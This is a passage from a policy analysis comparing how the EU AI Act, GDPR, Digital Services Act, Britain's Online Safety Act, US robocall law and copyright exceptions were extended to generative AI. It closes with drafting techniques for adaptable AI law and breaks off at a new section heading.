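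Legislators expected the threshold to need adjusting. *Recital 111*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls it an "initial threshold" and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. More efficient hardware pushes more ordinary models over the line, which argues for a higher threshold, while better algorithms produce powerful models with less training, which argues for a lower one. The Act's definition favours raising it, since "most advanced" is a relative standard that rises every year. Someone who worries that a model could help make a weapon will prefer to lower it, because a given ability remains just as dangerous when another company builds something stronger.

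The Commission can change the figure or supplement it with benchmarks by delegated act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, instead of the usual two. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power, and the 2026 amendments did not change the figure. I think adding benchmarks would help more than changing the figure, since no single figure would classify both R1 and Llama 3.1 correctly.

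### The code of practice

Legislators wrote each of the upper tier's duties in a few lines and left the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the code appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a much longer one on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to the safety chapter must write down how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model, they must also test for four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while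 xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A signatory can point to the code of practice to show that it complies with the Act, while Meta, which refused to sign, has to show this some other way. The Act originally let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Legislators removed that power in 2026, reasoning that the codes have limited legal effect anyway, and the Commission now publishes its view of whether a code is adequate. Without formal approval, the code is easier to revise when a new danger appears, but the EU's most specific safety rules bind companies only indirectly.

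### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The older part of the Act, on high-risk uses, requires things like suitable accuracy and good training data, and relies on technical standards to specify which tests satisfy those requirements. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they were late. Many governments were also late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the Act. A company making hiring software would have had to comply in August 2026 without knowing which tests its product had to pass.

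There was political pressure too. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for Parliament, recounts that dozens of European technology executives called for a pause in mid-2025 and that France and Germany pushed for a delay. The executives complained that American competitors could deploy AI freely. That argument is weak for sales in Europe, because the Act covers anyone who places AI on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It has more force for a European firm whose main market is its home market.

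On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its proposed *Digital Omnibus on AI* alongside its proposal on the GDPR. It wanted the high-risk rules to start a set time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė warned that companies would struggle to plan around this trigger if the Commission's criteria were unclear. Parliament and the Council removed the trigger and made the final deadlines fixed start dates.

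| Rule | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

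Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the failure of talks in April 2026 to a dispute over AI in regulated products. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Under the compromise, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), machinery makers will follow their own safety law instead of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Members of the European Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release of 16 June, *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, a little over seven months after the proposal and in roughly a third of the usual time.

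The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and any that form part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT falls into both categories. The AI Office will start from the risk assessment that OpenAI must prepare under the Digital Services Act, which should spare the company some duplicate work.

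### The ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

The Commission's proposal did not change the Act's list of banned practices, but Parliament and the Council added two bans during the negotiations, after the scandal over Grok. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

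A ban based only on intended purpose would have covered apps that advertise "undressing" but not Grok, which xAI sells as a general assistant. The legislators therefore added that a provider also breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking its output.

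| Situation | Position under the new bans |
| --- | --- |
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs | The provider breaks the law |
| A general image generator does the same on a simple request, with no filters | The provider breaks the law |
| A user gets round good filters with an elaborate trick | The provider is safe if it responds to reports of such misuse |
| A developer publishes a model, and someone retrains it to remove its safeguards | The first developer is probably safe |
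| A film studio makes a nude scene with the actress's explicit consent | Lawful |
| A generator puts a real woman in a bikini | Outside the ban |
| A man at home undresses a colleague with an app | National criminal law applies to him, and the ban applies only to the app's provider |

The ban does not cover generated images of people in bikinis, which is a gap because many of the Grok requests were for such images. The legislators limited the ban to exposed intimate parts and sexual activity partly to protect freedom of expression, and a wider ban would have been harder to defend in court. The ban also does not apply to people who use these tools privately at home, because the Act's duties for users cover only professional use.

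The test of reasonable safeguards will change with the technology. Legislators explained that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make such images less likely. A filter that complied with the Act in 2026 may therefore be too weak in 2029, even if the Act is not amended. This flexibility leaves providers uncertain, since nobody can tell them in advance how many failures are too many.

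### What the Act could change without a new law

Some have complained that the Act should not have needed a full amending law after two years, because it already gives the Commission several powers to update it.

| Change | Could the Commission make it alone? |
| --- | --- |
| Move the 10^25 threshold | Yes, by delegated act |
| Add a new high-risk use, such as another kind of hiring tool | Yes, within the eight areas that Annex III already lists |
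| Change the technical documents that providers must write | Yes, by delegated act |
| Write specifications where standards are late | Yes, by implementing act |
| Ban a practice | No |
| Postpone a date | No |

The EU needed a new law to ban sexual deepfake systems. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers them, and listing them there would only have made them high-risk, which means legal under certain conditions. The Act requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* sets out, but the Commission can only propose changes. That limit seems right, because taking a product off the market affects companies' rights and people's freedom of expression, and the EU treaty reserves such essential choices for legislators.

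It is less clear that the delay required an amendment. The Commission could not move the dates itself, but it could have used its power to write "common specifications" in place of the missing standards. Those might have given hiring companies something to test against by August 2026. But they would not have created the missing national authorities, and the Commission would have needed technical staff to write in months what the standards bodies had failed to finish in two years. It could also have issued guidance asking for leniency, but that would not have bound national authorities or courts. Once the August 2026 deadline could not be met, only an amendment could give companies legal certainty.

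The legislators might have avoided this in 2024 by tying the start of the rules to the arrival of the standards. The Commission proposed doing so in 2026, but the legislators chose fixed dates because companies can plan for them, though only as long as legislators keep to those dates.

### Did reopening the Act weaken it?

Critics think that amending a law before it applies rewards the companies that did not prepare. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė advised Parliament to rely on guidance, standards and templates where possible, and to amend the law only where necessary and demonstrably proportionate. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected to particular changes, including one that would have removed companies' duty to train their staff in the use of AI. Another would have ended the public registration of systems in high-risk areas that their providers had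 judged not to be high-risk.

Supporters reply that rules nobody can follow or enforce protect no one, and that the Act's structure is intact. Legislators also used the reopening to strengthen the Act by adding the two bans. They kept both duties that the authorities had defended, but in a lighter form. Companies must still support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee a particular level, and providers must still register but provide fewer details.

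The critics' better argument concerns a clause that drew less attention. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, and selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. Moving the date by 16 months therefore exempts products launched in that time, some of them permanently. If a company launches a program for ranking applicants in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the Rotterdam agency could still be buying it in 2032, and none of the high-risk requirements would apply. Only systems for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Lawmakers could have given companies the same time to prepare without this effect by postponing the duties but keeping the original cut-off for exemptions.

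Legislators told the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delay. If the standards are late again, the Commission still has no power to move the dates, but Parliament and the Council could, and a company that prepares early for December 2027 takes that risk.

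## Why some retrofits worked and others failed

The eight cases fill nine rows, because Britain and Japan took opposite approaches to data mining.

| Statute | Misfit | Route | Speed: prompting event to binding rule | Coverage | Survival | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US robocall law | Uncertain word ("artificial") | Agency ruling | 18 days | Calls with AI voices | Likely, though courts may now disagree | No measured effect |
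| GDPR | Duties don't suit AI models | Regulators' decisions and opinion, amendment pending | 4 months for Italy's order; no amendment 3 years 8 months later | Training and output | Court annulled Italy's fine; Cologne court accepted the legal basis | Changed in Europe |
| EU Digital Services Act | Uncertain scope | Commission decision | 10 months | Answers that use web search | No known challenge | Too early to tell |
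| EU AI Act | Duties tied to intended purpose | Rewritten as a draft, then amended | 32 months for model duties; 11 months for the deepfake ban | General-purpose models, sexual deepfake systems | Model duties intact, high-risk rules postponed | Most large developers signed a code |
| EU data mining exception | Exception perhaps too broad | Courts, then a clause in the AI Act | 32 months | Training, but perhaps not memorised copies | Court of Justice has yet to rule | Some companies plan to honour a shared opt-out |
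| Britain's Online Safety Act | Outside the scope definition | Power to amend | 85 days to the power; no rules by the autumn | Standalone chatbots mostly outside | Power intact but unused | X acted before the law changed |
| US Section 230 | Uncertain who provides a chatbot's words | Trial courts | None after 4 years | Claims mostly go ahead | No appellate ruling | Some new safeguards, cause unclear |
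| Japan's Article 30-4 | Exception perhaps too broad | Non-binding guidance | None needed for training; guidance after 15 months | Training | No court ruling yet | Unknown |
| Britain's section 29A | Exception too narrow | Amendment, dropped twice | None after 4 years | Commercial training stays outside | Neither proposal survived | None |

### How the times work out

The robocall figure covers the time from the fake Biden call on 21 January 2024 to the publication of the ruling on 8 February. The FCC's commissioners adopted the ruling on 2 February, 12 days after the call. Publication came 85 days after the agency began its inquiry into AI calls, which Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates to 15 November 2023.

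Britain also took 85 days, from Ofcom's statement on 3 February 2026 to the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April. But by then British ministers only had permission to write rules, whereas callers in the United States had a rule to obey after the same number of days. On 8 October, 247 days after Ofcom's statement, the Online Safety Act's scope had still not changed.

On 22 October 2025, OpenAI published its first user figure above the Digital Services Act's threshold, and the European Commission designated ChatGPT 313 days later. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had all reported crossing the threshold themselves, so measuring ChatGPT's size accounted for little of the delay. Most of it presumably went on deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is.

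Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its GDPR order on ChatGPT four months after the chatbot's release, but EU legislators had still not amended the regulation by December 2026. They moved faster on sexual deepfakes. Their ban on a whole type of system applied from 2 December 2026, 331 days after Ofcom first contacted X about Grok, which is about as long as the Commission took to classify one chatbot.

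The delay for cloned voices rises from 18 days to more than nine months when measured from the first known conduct to the first risk of a penalty. By the same measure, the delay for ChatGPT's search function will be more than two years, from October 2024 to January 2027.

### Wording that describes a function

Several of the successful extensions rely on wording that doesn't name a specific technology. For example, "artificial" covers a cloned voice, and "in any format" covers an answer written in prose. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ChatGPT decision confirms that the Digital Services Act is technologically neutral, or at least that it can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

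However, the Online Safety Act's scope definitions are technology-neutral too. "User-to-user service" describes what a service does, and the standalone Grok app does something else. "Computational analysis" in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act would cover training a chatbot if the purpose were non-commercial research. Saying that wording succeeds when it describes a function the new service performs is almost true by definition, and would not have helped anyone drafting a law in 2019.

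The legal wording that adapted well mostly describes what the person on the receiving end experiences, such as hearing an artificial voice on the phone or typing a question and getting information back. The wording that caused trouble describes how the provider arranges its business, such as whether it passes content from one user to another or what use the seller intends. Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act contains both kinds, and the disputed part is the requirement that a search engine be an "intermediary service". Section 230 also depends on where the information came from, and judges are still working out what that means for chatbots.

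The EU's data mining definition is an exception. It describes the miner's technique, yet German courts and an Advocate General have applied it to AI training with little difficulty.

### A narrow harm that almost everyone condemns

The FCC's decision on cloned voices was unanimous and bipartisan, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024). Sexual deepfakes led both the EU and Britain to legislate within months. Britain also imposed some duties without waiting for regulations. Stephenson Harwood reports that the Crime and Policing Act requires online platforms to take down, within 48 hours, intimate images shared without consent.

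Outrage is not enough to extend the law, though. Teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots caused at least as much public distress in the United States, and Congress passed none of the bills on AI companies' liability. In Britain the House of Lords narrowly dropped the criminal offences that Beeban Kidron had proposed, although hardly anyone defends a chatbot that helps plan a shooting. Outrage is not always necessary either, since the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act without any one scandal prompting it.

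Success seems to depend on whether the remedy is as narrow as the harm. A ban on systems that digitally undress people affects few legitimate businesses, while Kidron's offences or the repeal of Section 230 would affect many more.

### Organised interests on both sides

British ministers twice abandoned a wider data mining exception after creators organised against it. The GDPR clause on legitimate interest was added, removed and then restored while privacy groups and employers' associations lobbied over it. American bills on chatbot liability met well-funded opposition and stalled.

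But European authors and publishers are organised too, and developers can still train on their work in the EU if they respect opt-outs. The outcomes differ because the existing law stands when neither side can change it. British law already favoured creators, so they only had to block a change. Most judges and officials have read EU law as favouring developers, so authors there need an amendment if they want payment for training.

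This also fits Section 230, where judges still apply the 1996 text because Congress has not acted. It fits the GDPR less well, because national governments agreed on Article 88 bis despite opposition from noyb and EDRi. Resistance from France, Germany and Italy softened the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models but did not stop them.

Opposition can also come late. The FCC's ruling looked uncontroversial in 2024 partly because the people who wanted to use the technology had not yet asked to. The Club for Growth filed its petition on political calls two years later.

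### A bill already on its way

The government introduced the *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* in the Commons on 25 February 2025, according to its factsheets, almost a year before the Prime Minister promised to act on chatbots. The whole bill took 428 days to become law, so the 85-day figure measures how quickly ministers could add a clause to a bill that was nearly finished.

The EU's deepfake ban had the same advantage. The Commission had proposed its amendments to the AI Act 47 days before Ofcom contacted X, so members of the European Parliament could add the ban to them. The chapter on general-purpose models was likewise added to a draft already under negotiation. No legislature in the nine rows quickly extended a statute to AI with a bill written only for that purpose.

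The Online Safety Act is the awkward case. Parliament passed it without covering private conversations with a chatbot, even though the bill was still before Parliament for almost eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The Act's drafters had considered software that produces content, and section 216A, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted, lets ministers amend every provision that "mentions an automated tool or a bot". A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in February 2026 treated the gap in coverage as long known.

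Kidron's proposal on training data also had a bill in progress that could carry it, but the government opposed the proposal and conceded only a report. Using a bill in progress saves time when the government wants the change, but helps much less when the government opposes it.

### A regulator that can decide alone

Three regulators, the FCC, the Garante and the European Commission, made the three quickest binding decisions in the table. Section 230 has no such regulator, and no appellate court has yet ruled on how it applies to chatbots.

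Ofcom is an exception to this pattern. It can interpret the Online Safety Act on its own, and did so broadly in 2024. But during the Grok scandal, it said that any change to its powers "would be a matter for Government and Parliament".

The Commission and Ofcom were answering different questions, so comparing them does not show that the Commission was bolder. The Commission had to classify a chatbot that searches the web, which the British Act covers even more easily. Ofcom had to deal with pictures that a standalone app makes without searching. The Digital Services Act's coverage of such an app is also doubtful, so the Commission might have had much the same trouble with a scandal confined to one.

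A regulator that acts alone can also change its policy by itself. The FCC was developing AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency and has since shown signs of moving towards looser regulation, according to an Associated Press story published by Insurance Journal (2025).

### Duties that suit the new service

Consent and risk-assessment duties carried over to generative AI easily. A caller can ask for consent to use a cloned voice just as it would for a recording, and OpenAI can assess the risks of ChatGPT much as a social network assesses its own. Takedown duties fit chatbots poorly, as the Online Safety Act showed. Damian Collins told the Communications and Digital Committee that Canada's new Safe Social Media Act expressly says platforms have no obligation to scan proactively. Such a rule would be just as weak if Canada applied it to chatbots.

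The GDPR is the main exception. Its duties to correct and erase data are very hard to apply to a model's weights, but it has produced the clearest changes in what AI companies do. Italy's Garante dealt with this difficulty by accepting deletion where OpenAI could not correct errors.

The robocall law is the opposite case, because its consent rule suits AI voices well but fraudsters ignore it. A suitable rule makes compliance easier for companies that intend to comply, but does little to stop those that don't.

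### Which explanations work together

No single explanation fits all nine rows, but two work well together, namely whether the old wording fitted and whether a regulator could decide alone. Where both were true, as with cloned voices, ChatGPT's search function and the Italian order, a binding decision came within a year. Ofcom had the authority to decide, but the wording did not fit, so it had to wait for Parliament. The wording of the EU's data mining exception was good enough, but no regulator could settle its meaning, and the question is still before the Court of Justice.

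When a law's wording does not cover generative AI, only an amendment can extend it, and the other explanations then matter more. The deepfake ban could be added to an existing bill, and few people defended the conduct it targeted. The proposal to allow wider data mining in Britain faced determined opponents who were content with the existing law.

In Lyria Bennett Moses's comparison of legal responses to earlier inventions, American agencies acted alone to stretch disability law and the 1958 food additive ban against unfavourable wording, and courts rejected both readings. These examples support the view that a regulator's freedom to act achieves little without suitable legal text, and because they predate generative AI, they offer a separate check on it. They provide less evidence about lobbying. Bennett Moses also chose them to illustrate recurring problems, so technologies that the law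 accommodated easily are mostly missing.

*Law Proofing the Future* argues for leaving new technology to judges. The American chatbot lawsuits partly support that argument, because most of the suits have gone ahead under ordinary defamation, negligence and product law. But after four years, judges have still not settled how Section 230 applies to AI summaries.

### Reaching AI and changing behaviour

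An old law can cover AI without changing what anyone does. The two clearest examples of a company changing its conduct in only one jurisdiction came under the GDPR, when OpenAI changed ChatGPT for Italy and Meta gave Europeans an objection form.

In both cases the company risked losing time or access to a market before any final ruling. The Garante's order took effect at once, and Meta delayed its training after the Irish authority asked it to. Ofcom's nearest equivalent is to ask a court to make broadband providers block a site, which Ofcom says the law allows only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance.

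Fines come later and may go unpaid. The FCC (2024) proposed its $6 million penalty against Steve Kramer four months after the fake Biden call, and he has refused to pay it. In November 2025 a federal court also ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. He told Insurance Journal that he never responded to the suit because a jury had already acquitted him.

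The available figures on robocalls include all automated calls, not just those with AI voices. They come from YouMail, which sells call blocking.

| Period | Robocalls in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion |
| 12 months to July 2026 | 48.7 billion |

Call totals and scam losses can't show whether the ruling worked, because a drop in pharmacy reminders could lower the total while fraud with cloned voices grew. Telecompetitor's annual totals had stayed between about 50 and 55 billion calls for five years. The latest 12-month total, from ConsumerAffairs (2026), is the lowest since September 2022 and about 8% below the total for the year of the ruling. But the monthly total had risen by more than 15% since October 2025, and telemarketing and suspected scams made up nearly half of July's calls. CBS News reported that the money Americans lost to phone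 scams rose by 16% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

X restricted Grok in January 2026, before Parliament had changed the law. According to the report from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, X's retreat emboldened ministers, so the company's change of behaviour encouraged legislation.

Even among services plainly within the Online Safety Act's scope, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties came into force. Sir Jeremy Wright told the Lords committee that the lack of change might reflect a growing number of harms rather than a failing law. Lorna Woods thought it was too soon to judge because enforcement had barely begun. Either could be right, but bringing standalone chatbots into the Act would give children no more protection than Ofcom's enforcement provides.

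### What eight cases cannot show

These cases are well known because they produced lawsuits, scandals or new laws, which skews the sample. It omits successes where a statute probably applied to AI without dispute, as contract law does when a company buys a chatbot subscription, and failures where a statute might have helped but nobody tried to extend it. The proportion of successes in the table therefore doesn't show how often retrofits work in general.

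The cases also influence each other. Legislators used the AI Act to endorse readings of both the 2019 copyright directive and the Digital Services Act. The Grok scandal prompted amendments in London and Brussels within a few months. OpenAI is a party or a target in most of the rows. All but one of the statutes come from the EU, Britain or the United States. Countries with fewer technology lawyers, or with courts that defer more to ministers, may have had different results.

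The nine cases in the table are too few to test six explanations. The robocall ruling had suitable wording, a harm that people condemned, no organised opposition, a regulator able to act and a duty that suited the technology, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered most. Comparing cases with the same cause, such as the British and EU responses to Grok, is more informative, but there are few such cases.

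Several of the outcomes could still change. In early February 2026 the Online Safety Act looked like a clear failure, but less than three months later ministers had the power to rewrite it. The GDPR clause seemed unlikely to survive in April, but national governments had restored it by October.

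## Drafting AI law that can adapt

Existing laws were extended to generative AI fastest where their wording already fitted it and a single regulator could act. People drafting the next AI law can influence both conditions by choosing wording that is likely to cover later products, and by deciding who may change the rules afterwards and under whose supervision. Each technique has a drawback, usually less certainty for companies or less control for the legislature.

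### Wording that describes a function

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI by a list of programming techniques, but the final Act defines it by what a system does. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls the final definition future-proof and, surprisingly, technology-neutral, because it covers robots, video games, automated share trading and tax systems alike. Both definitions covered GPT-3, but legislators still had to add a chapter on general-purpose models because most of the Act's duties depended on a system's intended purpose. A technology-neutral definition does not help much if another clause assumes a particular kind of product.

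Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, argues that legislators should abstract away from concrete technologies only as far as the law both lasts and gives people enough legal certainty. These aims conflict because broader wording covers more future products but makes a company's current duties less clear. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, points out that supporters of technology neutrality use the term in several senses. A rule can treat competing products alike today and still not fit the products of twenty years later.

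A statute can also depend on a technology that it never names. Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that such laws rest on an image of a particular technology, and that new technologies expose this image. The *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one on which a user's content "may be encountered by another user, or other users, of the service". The definition names no product, but its drafters were plainly picturing something like a social network.

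Neutral wording can also make a law reach too far. In 1994 the US Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could wiretap. Congress was worried about digital telephone exchanges and said little about the internet, but it wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the FCC applied it to broadband and internet telephony over the objections of libraries and universities, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The general wording let the law cover new technology, as intended, but Congress had hardly considered what wiretap access would mean for the internet.

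Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, makes a broader case from American copyright law, which Linford (2016) describes in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*. Greenberg argues that legislators cannot predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new product. Companies then spend years litigating unclear cases, while Congress assumes that a neutral law needs no updating. Outcomes also depend on how judges view a product, so courts found different grounds for liability in three similar file-sharing services, Napster, Aimster and Grokster. Extending old rights to new businesses also tends to favour established companies.

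Greenberg would list categories of technology in the statute and let an agency decide whether a new product is equivalent to one of them. Most products that were not equivalent would be subject to a compulsory licence fee. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's criticism but doubts this remedy, because a list would replace one unclear boundary with several and copyright owners might have to wait for the agency to confirm their rights. He would prefer that judges award the owner payment in cases where they must now either ban a useful product or leave the owner with nothing.

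Narrow wording also lets companies design around the law. EU rules on genetically modified crops target one method, recombinant DNA technology. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites them as an example of rules that encourage developers to comply with the text while evading its purpose. In 2002 the US Congress ordered reports on an FBI tool for intercepting internet traffic, "the DCS 1000 program (or any subsequent version of such program)". That requirement would not have covered a replacement developed separately.

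Koops recommends mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. In *Technological Neutrality*, Craig similarly argues that true neutrality in copyright means recalibrating rights as circumstances change, not just extending them to each new technology. On either view, even well-worded laws will need later revision.

### Numbers that can change

A numerical threshold in a law usually gives companies more certainty than a description does, as ChatGPT's designation showed. The Digital Services Act's user threshold is also easy to update because it is tied to the EU's population.

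The AI Act's computing threshold has no such link, so the Commission has to decide when to move it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says the Act's updating mechanisms make it more adaptable, but warns that "overspecification can prove a trap" as technology and society change. It also notes that the Act's rules for the most advanced AI cover models, not whole systems. A company can make a product more capable by connecting the model to other software, and a new threshold for training computation would not capture that.

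Legislators could have indexed this threshold too, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would automatically fall below it. But the leading companies do not publish their total training computation, so the AI Office would have to obtain those figures. An indexed threshold would also rise even if a given model remained just as dangerous.

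### Powers to amend the law later

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy about how important various features were for keeping the AI Act up to date. On a scale starting at 1 ("not important at all"), updating the Act through delegated and implementing acts averaged 3.94, and its technology-neutral definition averaged 3.61. Judging by the totals, only 18 people answered each question, so the difference means little.

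Section 216A of the Online Safety Act lets ministers amend the Act to address illegal AI content, and is among the broadest powers of its kind. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) attributes the gap in the Act's coverage to "certain technicalities" of how some chatbots work. Ministers wanted to be able to act after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill. They considered the power constrained and predictable because it refers to duties that match or resemble those already in the Act.

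England and Fox (2026) reply in the Hansard Society briefing *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* that the section says only that regulations "include" such duties, so ministers are not limited to them. Ministers in this or a later government could also create criminal offences, impose charges or give themselves further powers. The government's own drafting guide presumes that significant changes belong in an Act. Lorna Woods also objected to the use of such wide-ranging powers when she spoke to Tech Policy Press for *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*.

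Making law through regulations saves less time than the government argues. According to England and Fox, regulations that need Parliament's approval typically become law within weeks, but a short bill on one subject can also pass in weeks or days. Most of the time goes on consulting people and settling the policy, which ministers must do either way. Courts can also strike down regulations, so if a statute leaves a scheme's central choices to regulations, one lawsuit can delay the whole scheme.

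Delegation can still be appropriate. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of ‘Henry VIII’ powers by successive governments* reports that the House of Lords Constitution Committee considers delegated powers necessary because they let Parliament concentrate on the important decisions. The committee objects to powers that let ministers decide policy as well as carry it out. Section 218 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* is much closer to the committee's idea of a proper power. It lets a minister add offences to the rules on fraudulent advertising, but only on the basis of how common such adverts are on the services concerned and the risk of harm they present. Those conditions allow companies to predict roughly how the power will be used and judges to check whether the minister has kept within it.

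A legislature can also limit delay by setting deadlines for regulations. The first regulations under the British power to restrict children's access to online services are due within 12 months of a progress statement, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. If ministers miss that deadline, they must explain why and produce the regulations within another six months. For illegal AI content, by contrast, Parliament required only a draft or a progress report.

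England and Fox suggest improving how MPs vote on regulations. A committee would first sort regulations by importance, and a new Commons committee would examine the major ones. MPs still could not rewrite the text, but they could amend the motion to approve it, making their approval conditional on particular changes. This would address much of the complaint about democratic control, though it would use some of the time that delegation is meant to save.

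### Codes, standards and guidance

Legislators can also put a general duty in the statute and leave the detail to documents that are easier to revise. The AI Act's code of practice was ready just before the duties it explains took effect, but a lack of technical standards helped delay the high-risk rules. A duty that depends on a later document needs a fallback, such as the Commission's power to write common specifications, and officials have to start preparing the fallback before the deadline.

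Industry influence is a bigger concern here than in an ordinary vote, because few people outside the affected companies have the time and expertise to write technical tests. The experts in *Governing rapid technological change* gave an average score of only 1.95 to the idea that EU policy should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the AI Act relies heavily on providers assessing their own high-risk systems and requires outside assessment only for biometric identification. It also finds that American lobbying for deregulation has influenced the EU's priorities in applying the Act.

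Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems still mostly check their own work, even though the code for general-purpose models was drafted with wide consultation. Wider consultation improves a test, but regulators need to inspect providers to make sure they apply it honestly.

Guidance is even quicker, but it raises a different problem of control. In May 2026 a Council draft of the GDPR amendments removed the Commission's proposed power to set binding criteria on pseudonymised data, in which a code or other substitute replaces a person's name. The draft instead required the European Data Protection Board to publish an opinion within 12 months. Truth on the Market objected that the regulators would define the limits of their own authority.

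The courts offer only a partial check on this. In February 2026 the Court of Justice confirmed that companies can challenge the board's binding decisions. But the General Court had earlier dismissed Meta's challenge to one of the board's opinions because the opinion was not legally binding, and an appeal was pending as of June. Truth on the Market has called for an independent review mechanism and mandatory assessments of whether the board's guidance is proportionate. Judges in ordinary cases can still ignore the guidance, but this protects only companies that can afford to be sued.

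### Reviews and expiry dates

A review clause requires officials to examine a law at a set time, while an expiry clause ends the law unless the legislature renews it. Systematic figures on how often officials use adaptation clauses are hard to find, but the statutes in the eight cases provide a small sample.

| Clause | What it provides | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act, user threshold | Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% | Unchanged, because the population has grown too little |
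| AI Act, computing threshold | Commission may change it | Apparently unchanged |
| AI Act, list of bans | Commission must review it yearly | Commission proposed no new ban in 2025, but Parliament and Council added two |
| Online Safety Act, section 216A | Ministers may amend the Act for illegal AI content | No regulations by the autumn |
| EU copyright directive, Article 30 | Commission must review it, from June 2026 at the earliest | No amendment proposed |
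| Data (Use and Access) Act, AI and copyright | Ministers had to report within nine months | Report published on the last permitted day |
| US robocall law | FCC may exempt some calls | Exemption for some landline calls, petition on mobile phones undecided |

Ministers met the only fixed deadline that had passed, but officials have not yet used any of the powers to bring AI services under a law or change a threshold. Most of these clauses are less than four years old, and a power can influence companies before anyone exercises it, so the sample is weak evidence about the next decade. It does suggest that officials make at least some response to a deadline and can leave a power unused indefinitely if it has none.

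American surveillance law offers an older test of expiry dates. In August 2007 Congress let the government collect the communications of people believed to be abroad without individual court orders, but only for six months. The law expired in February 2008 because Congress and the government could not agree on immunity for telephone companies that had helped with earlier surveillance. That July Congress passed a new version, valid until the end of 2012, that kept most of the first law and added the immunity. The expiry date made Congress debate the law again within a year, but the new law was no narrower.

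A fixed date can also come too early, so that legislators repeat an argument when nothing has changed, or too late, so that an obsolete rule stays in force for years. A law that names a particular technology has a built-in alternative to a date, because it stops applying when people move to something else, which is when legislators ought to look again. This is acceptable only if general law covers the gap until they act. In the American chatbot lawsuits, defamation, negligence and product law have largely done so.

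Reviews also carry a risk, because each one invites lobbying by those who want weaker rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules as a reason to doubt whether the system can correct itself. But reopening a law can also strengthen it, as the ban on sexual deepfake systems shows.

### A general duty of care

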